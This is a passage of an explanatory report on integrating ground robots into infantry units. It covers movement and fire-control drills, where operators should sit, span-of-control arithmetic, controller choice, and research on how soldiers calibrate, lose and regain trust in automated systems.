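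A drill to correct this would start with the rule that the riflemen move at the planned time whether or not the robot is ready. Before the exercise, the leader decides how long to wait for the robot in each phase and what the unit will do without it. Only the operator keeps track of the robot, so nobody else has a reason to look back. In one phase, an instructor stops the robot without warning and times how long the riflemen take to move off again. If the unit also runs the same route with no robot, the difference between the two times roughly measures how much the unit depends on it.

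De Boisboissel also thinks that a robot set to follow a soldier should stop by itself and back off to an earlier position when the soldier dives into a ditch under fire. Otherwise the robot may roll right up to the ditch and show the enemy where he is, and he has no attention to spare for controlling it. The operator would need to know about this setting in advance, or he could mistake the retreat for a fault.

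### Riflemen who fire first

The platoon at Fort Moore had the opposite problem. Its riflemen often fired before the ground robots had made contact. This revealed the soldiers' positions to the enemy, which the robots were there to prevent.

The riflemen shot at an enemy they could see, as infantry training normally teaches. The spacing may also have partly caused the problem, because riflemen close behind the robots will often see the enemy at the same moment it appears on the robots' cameras. If so, a bigger gap would help more than stricter discipline, as long as the radio link works at that distance.

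In the matching fire-control drill, the leader picks a line on the ground, such as a road or a hedge, and the riflemen hold their fire until the robots have crossed it and the leader of the ground robots reports contact. They may always fire in self-defence, because waiting for a robot would be too dangerous with an enemy 30 metres away. In a mock battle, an umpire can record whether a robot or a rifleman fired first in each contact. That count would show whether the drill was working and could replace Young and Winstead's "often" with a number.

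The two drills conflict over whether soldiers should wait for the robot. Leaders can reconcile them by teaching soldiers to wait for it before shooting but not before moving. If the robot drops out, the riflemen become the front line, and a soldier still holding his fire for a robot stuck in a stream half a kilometre back is in great danger. The operator therefore needs a short radio call for "robot out", and every rifleman has to know that it ends the restriction on firing.

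### Faster alone: Haraka Storm and Fort Bragg

Robots can be much faster than soldiers when nobody has to walk beside them. *UGVs put to the test*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes a trial during Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. An anti-tank platoon from the Royal Regiment of Scotland, playing the enemy, covered a small ground robot called Gereon with foliage and sent it up to 10 kilometres forward to watch the other side. Captain Nathan McCrae, the platoon commander, said the robot took about 40 minutes to reach a position with a good view, significantly faster than a patrol. If it went the full 10 kilometres, it averaged 15 kilometres an hour. Soldiers on foot would need at least two hours to cover that distance, and longer if they tried to stay hidden.

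McCrae said the time saved on planning and scouting also let his soldiers rest more. In one mission the robot found an armoured vehicle and sent the data to headquarters. This enabled a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target) to hit the vehicle.

*ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that ARX Robotics sent two of its Gereon robots to Kenya with the British Army's 4 Brigade for the 2026 exercise. The robots identified targets and passed them to ASGARD, a targeting network that uses artificial intelligence. ARX says this made finding a target, deciding what to do and striking it ten times faster. By December the figure had appeared in headlines such as *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026).

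The claim comes from the manufacturer, and West gives no timings to support it. It is also about how quickly information moves, not how quickly a unit moves. If a robot needs 40 minutes to reach its hiding place, a faster network does not shorten that time. The gain is greatest when the robot is already in place, as it was when a battalion of the Duke of Lancaster's Regiment used a Gereon as a remote sentry over an important supply route. There, the robot did not have to keep up with a march or risk delaying a patrol behind it.

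American engineers tried using robots for *breaching*, which means opening a lane through mines, wire or other obstacles, usually under enemy fire. The troops behind them cannot advance until the lane is open. Engineers traditionally did some of this work by hand, for example by throwing a hook on a rope and dragging it back to set off tripwires. Colonel Jeff Burges, whose engineer brigade was running an experiment called Sandhills 2.0, told reporters at Fort Bragg in August 2026 that "gone are the days of a soldier running with a grapnel hook," according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

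In *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, Allums (2026) describes how soldiers built a digital route and sent autonomous trucks along it to breach an obstacle. One vehicle carried a line charge, a long tube of explosive that crosses the obstacle and clears a path when it explodes. Drones watched overhead, and a truck with a gun turret shot down enemy drones after a person authorised it to fire.

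The Army says the trucks sped up the attack, but Allums does not report how long a breach took with or without them. The manufacturers' developers also worked beside the soldiers, so the test does not show how quickly an ordinary engineer company could do the same.

Breaching is also an exception to the rule against waiting. An assault force cannot drive through a minefield until the lane is open, and a robotic truck that stalls halfway blocks the only lane. The best precaution is probably a second lane, or a crewed vehicle ready to push the truck aside. The Army will soon need to settle such questions. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army chose four companies in July to build breaching robots that soldiers can control from out of sight, and that it plans an assessment in early 2027.

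### Where the operator belongs

De Boisboissel argues that a soldier in contact with the enemy cannot pilot a robot. He writes that a person in intense combat can keep track of about seven things at most, a figure he takes from the French officer Michel Goya's study of behaviour under fire. The soldier's weapon, the sights and sounds around him, his orders and the positions of his comrades take up nearly all of that capacity, and he may even forget that the robot exists.

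De Boisboissel would put the operators slightly to the rear, where it is safer, in a "robotic support" team close to the commander. The team would steer every robot in the fight, including those that carry explosives into a building. Soldiers at the front could take over a robot on request when they were better placed to use it. He warns that even in the rear, operators face a tunnel effect, in which an operator who stares at his robot's picture loses track of the battle around him.

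The general point is believable even if the number seven is not exact, because it is hard to steer by camera while someone is shouting at you. But de Boisboissel's argument rests on reasoning about stress, and he calls for a study of soldiers under fire with and without robots.

The Fort Moore platoon seems at first to contradict him, because its robot-dog operators entered buildings with the leading squad. An operator a few hundred metres back could have seen the same picture, but would have had to describe it by radio to soldiers about to climb the stairs.

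The arrangement fits de Boisboissel's argument better than it seems to. The robot dogs had no weapons, and each task was short. The rest of the squad could cover the operator while he looked at his screen, so in practice he worked as a protected scout. If shooting starts on the stairs, he has to either swap the controller for his rifle or keep driving and rely on the others to protect him. Mock battles cannot show how well an operator would make that choice.

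Staying close to the robot also helps the operator keep radio contact. In the Modern War Institute essay, former bomb-disposal technician Jorge Rivero recalls that his team regularly lost contact with its robot around buildings and ditches. This was the most common reason its missions failed, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. Moving the operator back protects the operator, but if the link breaks, someone else may have to go where the robot was meant to go.

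Ukrainian crews have worked from much further back than de Boisboissel suggests. The operators of the machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days sat in a shelter about four kilometres behind the line, according to Washington Monthly (2026). On the Kupiansk front, DW watched a brigade send out a supply robot whose pilot was 40 kilometres away. The accompanying drone's pilot was at another post, about 20 kilometres away.

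These distances suit the jobs because a supply robot follows a path at night with no friendly soldiers around it, and a gun robot in a fixed position hardly moves. A video delay of a few seconds is usually tolerable in both cases, but it would not be on a staircase. The remote pilot also cannot hear a track grinding or walk over to free a wheel.

The operator's position therefore depends on how soon other people need what the robot finds and on how far the link reaches. If they need it within seconds, he belongs with the leading squad, and somebody has to guard him. Otherwise he is better off in the rear, possibly very far back. In either case, de Boisboissel's main point is right that no one should have to drive a robot and fight with a rifle at the same time. He also thinks riflemen have more confidence in an operator who shares some of their danger, so putting the operator in a shelter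 40 kilometres away does not help cohesion.

### How many robots one operator can manage

The usual estimate of an operator's span of control depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away from it. *Interaction time* is how long he needs to put it right when it needs him again. The formula is:

robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

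Suppose each robot can drive unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While one robot drives, the operator has time to help three others for 20 seconds each, so he can manage 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 robots. If each robot can drive unattended for only 20 seconds, he can manage 20 / 20 + 1 = 2.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the formula from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes. In the first example, a robot takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter, so four robots take all of the operator's time. With teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero and one robot takes nearly all of the operator's time, so the operator can handle only one.

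The formula also shows why span of control and pace conflict. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an easy way to lengthen neglect time is to slow the robot down, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the robot that could be left alone for 60 seconds can be left for about 120, and the formula gives seven robots per operator instead of four, but the attack also moves at half the speed.

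Trust also affects how many robots an operator can manage. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a user who distrusts a robot steps in much sooner. An operator who checks a robot after 20 seconds, when it would have been fine for 60, can manage two robots instead of four.

Four robots is an upper limit, because it keeps the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of the 80-second cycle is 56 seconds, which is enough for two robots at 20 seconds each but not for three.

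The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. In practice, two may get into trouble together, and one of them has to wait. Or the operator may not realise that a robot has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

robots per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the first example waits an average of 20 seconds for the operator, the result is 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5, or two in practice.

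In one simulation, each person supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including waiting times cut operators' predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators did not realise that an aircraft needed attention. In a highly automated version, where a person had to handle only exceptions, queues were shorter, but operators still missed problems and capacity fell by 36 per cent.

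Their evidence comes from simulated aircraft, and ground robots probably can't be left alone for as long. Olsen and Goodrich expect neglect time to shrink as obstacles become denser, and aircraft meet fewer obstacles than ground robots do. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that vehicles work independently, but one ambush or one jammer can stop every robot in a platoon within seconds. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) raise the most important objection in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They argue that neglect and interaction times are useful only if somebody can schedule the operator's attention in advance, which is often impractical in combat.

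A result from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seems to overturn all this. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises at US Army urban training sites, where one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles. Adams said in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* that the commanders' estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

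The swarm commanders directed vehicles in groups rather than driving or looking after each one. Adams told Oregon State University that they picked a "play", a ready-made plan for a group of vehicles, and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football. One instruction can therefore cover dozens of robots. If a play takes 20 seconds to give and runs for 60, the formula still gives four, but now that means four groups. The commander can steer the swarm but knows little about any single robot, so he would struggle to pass the five-part test of control for each one. Overload lasting a few minutes is also easier to accept in an exercise than during an ambush.

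### The third control vehicle

The US Army's experience in 2024 was much closer to the low end of these figures. That summer, a platoon from the 7th Cavalry tested stand-ins for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a planned scout and escort for crewed vehicles. The soldiers steered the robots from control vehicles that followed them.

Two accounts of the trial give different ratios of control vehicles to robots. The Army's own report, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024), states that the platoon used two control vehicles for four robots in July, found that it needed a third, and used three for four in September. The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* gives three control vehicles for every two robots, twice the September ratio. The Army's figure is right and the subheading is a mistake, since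 the text under it also describes four robots and a third control vehicle.

According to Breaking Defense, each control vehicle was to carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, with each pair operating one robot. The publication did not know whether the third vehicle also carried five. If so, the platoon grew from 10 soldiers to 15 for its four robots.

| Unit | Soldiers | Ground robots | Soldiers per robot |
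|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Moore ground section | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Cavalry platoon, July 2024 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cavalry platoon, September 2024 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |

The cavalry figures assume five soldiers in every control vehicle. The Fort Moore figure counts three ORIGINs and two robot dogs, and includes the section leader.

The span-of-control formula doesn't explain the third vehicle, because with remote driving it gives one robot per operator, and in July each robot already had two people. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, then head of the Army's armour school, told Lacdan that the platoon needed the extra vehicle to work effectively and to operate across different radio networks. The soldiers also had to learn to talk to one another while reporting to their company commander. The platoon therefore probably needed help with communication and command at least as much as with driving.

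Interaction time counts only attention to robots, so it leaves out the operator's other work. An operator who spends 20 of every 80 seconds on the radio has 60 left, enough for three robots instead of four even before counting any waiting time. Many operators in an infantry unit will also have to read a map, listen for drones or move to a new position.

The ratio of soldiers to robots matters more as armies plan to use more robots. Oliverio reports that two retired American soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will make a real difference only when a brigade has enough robots to change how the whole brigade fights. At 3.75 soldiers per robot, 100 robots would need 375 soldiers, roughly half a battalion. Colonel Scott Shaw, then a capability planner at Fort Moore, told Lacdan that in some cases the Army still had two soldiers to one robot and was working towards one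 soldier controlling many.

### Choosing a controller

A better controller is one of the cheaper ways to reduce an operator's workload, because it can shorten interaction time. Army officials told DefenseScoop in October 2023 (*‘The simpler, the better’*) that soldiers had surprised them by preferring a laptop with a keyboard and mouse to an elaborate controller shaped like a Formula One steering wheel. One operator explained that he played the video game War Thunder every day and could control several robots the same way.

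Soldiers' preferences are useful, but they are a poor guide to performance. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) reports a laboratory test in which 20 soldiers, all but one of them enlisted infantrymen, tried eight controllers. They used seven to drive a robotic vehicle round an obstacle course and five to shoot at 20 stationary targets. The soldiers liked controller C8 best for shooting, but they hit all the targets faster with C3. They used about the same number of rounds with every controller. They finished the obstacle course faster with C3 than with C4, and had fewer collisions with C3 than with C1 or C4.

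The sample was small, the targets didn't move and nobody was tired. Cheng wants later tests to include fatigue and the sensory conflict an operator feels when he sits in one moving vehicle and steers another on a screen, as the cavalry platoon's operators had to do. Even so, the result is a good reason to time soldiers as well as question them, because the questionnaire favoured the slower gunnery controller.

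Major General Curtis Buzzard, then the commander at Fort Moore, told DefenseScoop that he did not want soldiers carrying five controllers, each with its own type of battery and training. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman cared less about the shape of the controller than about common software, so that a soldier could switch between robots without learning a new system. Common software would also make de Boisboissel's arrangement workable, because a rifleman can take over a robot from an operator in the rear only if he has a compatible controller and has practised using it.

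## How soldiers come to trust a robot, and how training corrects that trust

Training has to make soldiers confident in a robot and also teach them when to check it. An operator who keeps taking back control gets little use from a robot that works well. In the span-of-control example, distrust alone cut the number of robots one person could manage from four to two. But it is dangerous for an operator to stop watching a robot that works badly.

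Much of the research builds on *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). They write that people tend to rely on machines they trust and reject ones they distrust, but that trust does not completely determine what people do. A soldier who distrusts a scout robot may still send it up the stairs first because otherwise he would have to go himself.

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises Lee and See's three grounds for trust as performance, process and purpose. A soldier may trust a robot because it found the last six booby traps, because he understands how its sensors work, or because he believes in what its designers built it for. Only the first reason depends on what the robot has already done. *Trust in automation* also describes trust that comes from analogy or feeling rather than reasoning. A soldier may carry his opinion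 of an old robot over to the new model, or distrust the new model because he dislikes the look of it.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the two opposite mistakes their usual names. *Misuse* means relying on a machine uncritically, without allowing for its failures. *Disuse* means neglecting a machine that would have helped. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, set out the possibilities in a grid, which they derive from experiments by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues:

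| | Operator trusts the robot | Operator distrusts the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does the task better than he would | Justified reliance | Disuse |
| Robot does the task worse than he would | Misuse | Justified self-reliance |

The grid compares the robot's performance with the soldier's, so a robot that finds only half the hidden explosives is still worth using if soldiers find a third of them.

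### Calibration in numbers

Suppose a scout robot checks buildings for threats, and one building in ten hides one. The robot finds 90 per cent of the threats and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the safe buildings. Then fog comes down and the robot finds only 50 per cent of the threats, while its false alarms stay the same. Over 1,000 buildings, the results would be:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
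|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 90 | 50 |
| Threats missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Safe buildings reported "clear" | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong "clear" reports | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 50 of 905 (5.5%) |
| False alarms among all alarms | 45 of 135 (33%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |

In fog, a "clear" report is nearly five times as likely to be wrong, but it looks the same on the operator's screen. An operator whose trust is calibrated responds to the report according to the conditions. He might accept it on a bright morning, but in fog send the robot round again or have the squad enter as if someone were inside.

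Operators learn only slowly from experience that the robot's "clear" reports are less reliable in fog, because wrong reports are rare even then. If 100 operators each followed 20 "clear" reports in fog, about 32 would never get a wrong one, and might reasonably conclude that fog makes no difference. In clear weather, about 21 of the 100 would get at least one wrong report in their first 20, and might decide that the robot is worse than it is. Luck alone could therefore lead some soldiers to rely on the same robot too much (misuse) and others too little (disuse).

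False alarms damage trust faster because there are more of them. A third of this robot's alarms are false even in good weather. In a district where only one building in a hundred hides a threat, about 85 per cent would be false, even though the robot works as well as before. *Humans and Automation* names false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and explains that they often arise because nobody considered how rare the danger was when setting the alarm. Operators will probably start ignoring alarms after a few days unless they understand why so many are false, in which case they can treat an alarm as a reason to look again.

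### First expectations

Soldiers have opinions about a robot before they have worked with it. In Dzindolet's experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with a computer aid. Abbass and colleagues report that people with no experience of the aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, and that they kept trusting it when their own judgement was better.

Future officers were much warier in a 2019 survey of 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to C4ISRNET, a significant majority said they would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the picture-sorting aid, unlike the weapons in the survey, cannot shoot anyone. The same recruit might trust a supply robot too much and an armed one too little.

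When people have no other information about a robot, they judge it by its looks and by who supplied it. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, interviewed 22 people who had just searched a large room with two small wheeled robots. One participant trusted the robots because a university had brought them. Another thought they looked well made, like little Mars rovers, and a third dismissed them as toys. Some were sure that one robot was much faster than the other, although both had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

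*Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) examined how much such judgements depend on the person. In the study, 118 psychology students played a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy through a simulated town with a robot, which the students could not see. At each of 24 stops, they looked at the scene for about 20 seconds and read the robot's verdict of "safe" or "threat". They then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the verdict and how likely they were to act on it. The robot's messages cited physical evidence, such as the X-ray image of a weapon, for half the students, and signs of people's intentions, such as agitated speech, for the other half.

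The average trust rating was about 3.5, and the type of evidence made little difference. Whether the robot's report matched the scene mattered much more. Trust was around 4 when the robot reported a threat among broken windows and angry people, or safety on a tidy street, and fell to about 2.5 when its report contradicted what the students could see.

Lin and colleagues consider this broadly rational, and the arithmetic partly supports them. An alarm from the robot in the worked example would be right about 15 per cent of the time where one building in a hundred hides a threat, and 95 per cent where half of them do. A soldier should therefore doubt an alarm more on a quiet street. But he uses a robot mainly to detect what he cannot see himself. In one scene, for example, seven people were near a bus stop outside some offices, and the robot reported that its X-ray camera had detected a weapon.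 An operator who believes the robot only when it confirms his own impression gains little from having it.

Trust was lower among students who tended to think that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, and among those who disliked the idea of working with robots. Together, the attitude questionnaires accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in trust, though some of that is probably chance because there were so many scales. Lin and colleagues suggest that armies could pick operators with moderate scores, or adapt the training to emphasise the robot's weaknesses for enthusiasts and its strengths for sceptics.

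Adapting the training would cost little and do no harm even if it didn't help. Selection is harder to justify on this evidence. The students never found out whether the robot was right, so the experiment cannot show which of them trusted it the right amount, or whether their attitudes would stay the same after a week with a real robot.

### The first errors

Trust can fall quickly once people see a machine fail. Dzindolet's participants trusted the aid too much at first, but after some experience with it they tended to use it too little, even when it performed better than they did. They moved from misuse to disuse although the aid had not changed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that failures affect people's trust more than good experience does. This caution is sensible where one failure can kill, but it also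 means that soldiers may leave a robot unused for months after a few unlucky failures in its first week.

Abbass and colleagues report that disuse disappeared when Dzindolet's team kept showing participants how the aid's performance compared with their own. Dzindolet's own account does not go that far, so it is safer to conclude that feedback reduces disuse. Feedback probably helps because people notice the machine's mistakes but are unaware of many of their own, as when a soldier walks past a hidden dummy without seeing it.

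An infantry company could copy the method in a day. Instructors hide dummies in 20 of 40 buildings, let the robot and a squad search all 40 separately, and post both scores. In the evening they move the dummies and repeat the search in smoke or darkness. If the robot beats the squad by day and loses to it at night, the soldiers will learn that its advantage depends on conditions, and they will learn this better than they would from a briefing on sensor ranges. The instructors should also tell the soldiers that dummies are far more common in the exercise than threats will be on most real streets, or the soldiers will learn to expect the wrong number of false alarms.

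### Practising with deliberate errors

Instructors can also make the machine fail on purpose. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check all of this by clicking on gauges, but had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

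The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it silently missed two out of ten faults, and the experimenters told the students after each session how well they had detected them.

In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed faults. The practised group had also checked more during quiet periods, with about 19 clicks a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did almost equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent overlooking it. The first group had learned more from one real failure than from the warning. Mistakes in a spacecraft simulation harm no one, but soldiers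 who enter a building because of a wrong "clear" may be killed before they can learn from the error.

Finally, the aid misidentified a fault, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Practice with missed faults made no difference this time. Most of those who made the mistake had checked too few gauges, but about a fifth had looked at every gauge they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed it.

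In an earlier experiment, the same Berlin group gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when the aid gave no alert. In both experiments, training protected people only against the kind of error they had practised handling.

A later experiment found much the same limit when it gave operators a three-hour test a week after their training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow it when it gave a wrong diagnosis instead. The differences in trust that the training had produced also disappeared during the test, which suggests that people soon judge a machine by how it seems to be behaving rather than by what they learned in training.

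These experiments are small, with groups of about a dozen, so 18 per cent is only two people. None of the participants was cold, frightened or short of sleep. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners when they have several tasks to do at once, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite other evidence.

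The conflict is partly about what counts as practice. Repeating a task with an aid that works teaches people that it works, so it does not make them more watchful. Planted errors did make the Berlin students more watchful. But some students saw all the evidence and still ordered the wrong repair. They fit the review's more pessimistic view, and more planted errors might not have helped them.

Armies still have good reason to include deliberate errors in robot training, because the benefit was greatest at the first failure, when soldiers need it most. Instructors would have to cover each kind of error separately. For a scout robot, these include at least missing a gunman, raising a false alarm, labelling an armed man as a civilian, and showing a frozen picture that still looks live.

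The right number of errors to plant is harder to settle. In clear weather, about one in 86 of the robot's "clear" reports is wrong, so at that rate an operator might finish the course without seeing a wrong one. If the instructor makes every fifth report wrong, the operator gets plenty of practice but may come away believing the robot is useless. The best compromise is probably to plant many errors early, tell the trainees the true rate, and run the last exercise close to that rate.

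### Letting Marines teach the robot

Major Daniel Yurkovich of the US Marine Corps argued in his Naval Postgraduate School thesis that Marines will not trust a robot's artificial intelligence unless they understand it and train with it regularly. He wanted them to shape the robot as well as practise with it, so he proposed that each Marine keep a removable device holding the robot's AI and train it often in a simulator. For a mission, the Marine would plug the device into a robot body from a shared pool, then go over the mission with the robot in an after-action review.

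In February 2020 Yurkovich tested part of the idea at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. According to C4ISRNET, he used 40 volunteers from the Marines' infantry school, all but three in their last weeks of training. The task was room clearing. Chagoya (2020), in *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming*, describes how Marines "trained" the robot in a video game and then judged the real robot's work from a safe room nearby. The researchers told one group that its training in the game would determine how the robot behaved, and told the other that an engineer's code would.

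The trial didn't settle which approach works better, which C4ISRNET attributes to the small number of trainees and the limited time. Chagoya's account is more positive. He reports that one of the researchers concluded that Marines who take part from the start would trust the robot more in real operations. But he gives no figures, so C4ISRNET's account is more reliable.

Regular practice is the better supported of Yurkovich's two proposals. An operator who works with the robot every day sees many more of its reports, including more of the rare wrong ones, but he can learn from those only if someone tells him which they were. Teaching the robot is more doubtful, because a soldier may come to trust a machine for doing what he would have done, even if that was a bad idea.

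An experiment with students in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) shows how this could happen. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town. At each site, software recommended either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot to go in first. Going in without the robot saved time but reduced the participant's health if a gunman was inside. One version of the software estimated how each participant weighed safety against speed and adopted the same priorities, while another kept its own.

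In the second of two experiments, with 24 students, trust averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the version that adopted the students' priorities, and 0.42 for the version that kept its own. The students followed about 36 of the first version's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 for the other, and found the work less frustrating. However, their teams did not score significantly better.

That isn't necessarily overtrust, since people may reasonably prefer an adviser who shares their priorities. But a Marine who has taught a robot to rush will probably also be happy when it does. In the other experiment, with 30 students, the software started with a good estimate of what people like them wanted. Adapting further did not raise trust, and the students said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive version. Bhat and Shi suspect that its changes made it harder to predict.

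Prediction is one of the five parts of control, and others in the squad also need to be able to predict what the robot will do. If the Marine who trained it is wounded, the rifleman who takes over has to work with behavior the robot learned from someone else. The larger study Yurkovich has proposed would be more useful if it measured how many of the robot's errors each group caught as well as how much each group trusted it, and if it had the Marines swap robots halfway through.

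### Losing trust and repairing it

A robot that stops answering gives its operator less information than one that makes a visible mistake. Milivojevic and colleagues staged the first kind of failure in the Bristol search. Their 22 participants (20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter) searched one floor of a former department store for imaginary gas leaks. They could check some pipes alone with a tablet, but at others they had to call one of the two robots and wait while it scanned the pipe for ten seconds. The robots appeared autonomous, but two experimenters were secretly driving them, and no participant suspected it.

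For half the participants, the robots were unresponsive from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet showed a warning of a possible communications problem, then responded to every call with "Robot is unavailable" while the robots continued their rounds. Participants then received a message that communications were back.

The participants who had the outage trusted the robots significantly less afterwards than those who had not. They sent the two robots about 35 messages and took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish, compared with 12 messages and 6 minutes 15 seconds in the other group. Most often, they first tried the other robot. One participant stood still and kept pressing the button, while another carried on and came back to the unfinished pipes later. One first suspected a signal fault, but began to question the robots' integrity after the problem had happened three or four times. Others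 called the robots rude or selfish, while some assumed they were busy with something more important.

Trust only partly recovered. One participant said he would return to "half trust" because he now knew that the robot could cut out for a long time. The participants who had the outage still finished about as many of the shared tasks as the others did. They couldn't complete those tasks without a robot, so they used one whatever they thought of it. Soldiers at a position that gets its water by robot would be in the same situation, so a commander who sees them still using the robot after a failure cannot conclude that they trust it again.

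Most interviewees thought a proper explanation could repair trust. The message "Robot is unavailable" gives neither a reason nor an expected wait. A message such as "link lost, robot finishing its round" would at least let the operator decide whether to go on alone. The experiment did not test better messages, so their value is a reasonable guess.

Explanations also lose their effect when a robot keeps failing. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed three times, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's belief that it was trustworthy. This may be good for an army. If a robot has failed three times because water gets into its camera, the operator is right to distrust it, and an apology would make his judgement worse. The mechanic should repair the camera first, and then the operator can watch the robot drive through the same puddle ten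 times and decide whether to trust it.

Kalluri's own work is a computer model with no human participants. In each run, five simulated people and five simulated robots share tasks for about 33 simulated hours, and rules raise or lower each person's trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust ended up highest, at 73, in teams whose robots were only 40 per cent reliable, and lowest, at 38, in teams whose robots were 90 per cent reliable.

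Most of that gap existed at the start. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the bad robots and 20 for the good ones, to represent a team with bad memories. Over the run, trust in the bad robots rose by 3 points and trust in the good ones by 18. The model also reproduced only four of the eight relationships Kalluri tested it against, and its simulated people gained more trust from successes than they lost from failures, the reverse of the usual finding with real people. It therefore gives no reason to think that soldiers would go on trusting a robot that fails at most of its tasks. It does raise the possibility that a robot's bad reputation outlasts its faults by days or weeks, which an army could test on real soldiers.

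### Measuring trust

An instructor who wants to correct a soldier's trust in a robot has to know how much the soldier trusts it, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. Milivojevic and colleagues used a 14-question survey before and after the search, while Bhat and Shi had students rate their trust on a slider after every site, with the mission clock stopped. Repeated ratings show how trust changes from one site to the next, but soldiers can't pause an infantry attack to give them. Soldiers may also give the answer they think their sergeant wants.

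Measured trust can also depend on which question people are asked. In Bhat and Shi's experiment with 30 students, slider ratings did not differ between the versions of the software, but answers to questions about willingness to rely on them did. The students in Lin and colleagues' simulation had slightly more confidence in the robot's verdicts than readiness to act on them.

Behaviour is harder to fake. Bahner and colleagues recorded which gauges students looked at before accepting a diagnosis from an automated aid. Students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant gauges on earlier faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted the wrong diagnosis. An instructor with a similar record could identify careless checkers before anything went wrong.

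It is hard to know what a behaviour means. In Bristol, participants stayed significantly closer to one robot than to the other. The researchers had thought that closeness might indicate trust, but most participants had simply set off in the same direction as that robot. People may have sent the 35 messages during the outage because they were anxious about the robots, or just because they had a button to press.

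Physiological signals, such as heart rate, can be recorded without questioning the soldier, so in principle they could be used to measure trust even during an attack. Rindfuss and colleagues model trust from such signals together with measures built into the task. In combat, however, a soldier's heart also races because someone is shooting at him. Lin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how anxious students said they felt and how much they said they trusted the robot. Those students were only sitting in front of a screen, but if the same is true of soldiers, an instructor could learn very little about trust from a sensor that mainly picks up fear.

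| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 14 questions before and after a search (Milivojevic and colleagues) | Misses changes during the task |
| Repeated rating | Slider after each of 40 sites (Bhat and Shi) | Interrupts the task |
| Checking behaviour | Gauges viewed before a repair (Bahner and colleagues) | Needs a detailed record of what the operator looks at |
| Physiological signals | Signals combined with task measures (Rindfuss and colleagues) | Fear and effort may look like distrust |

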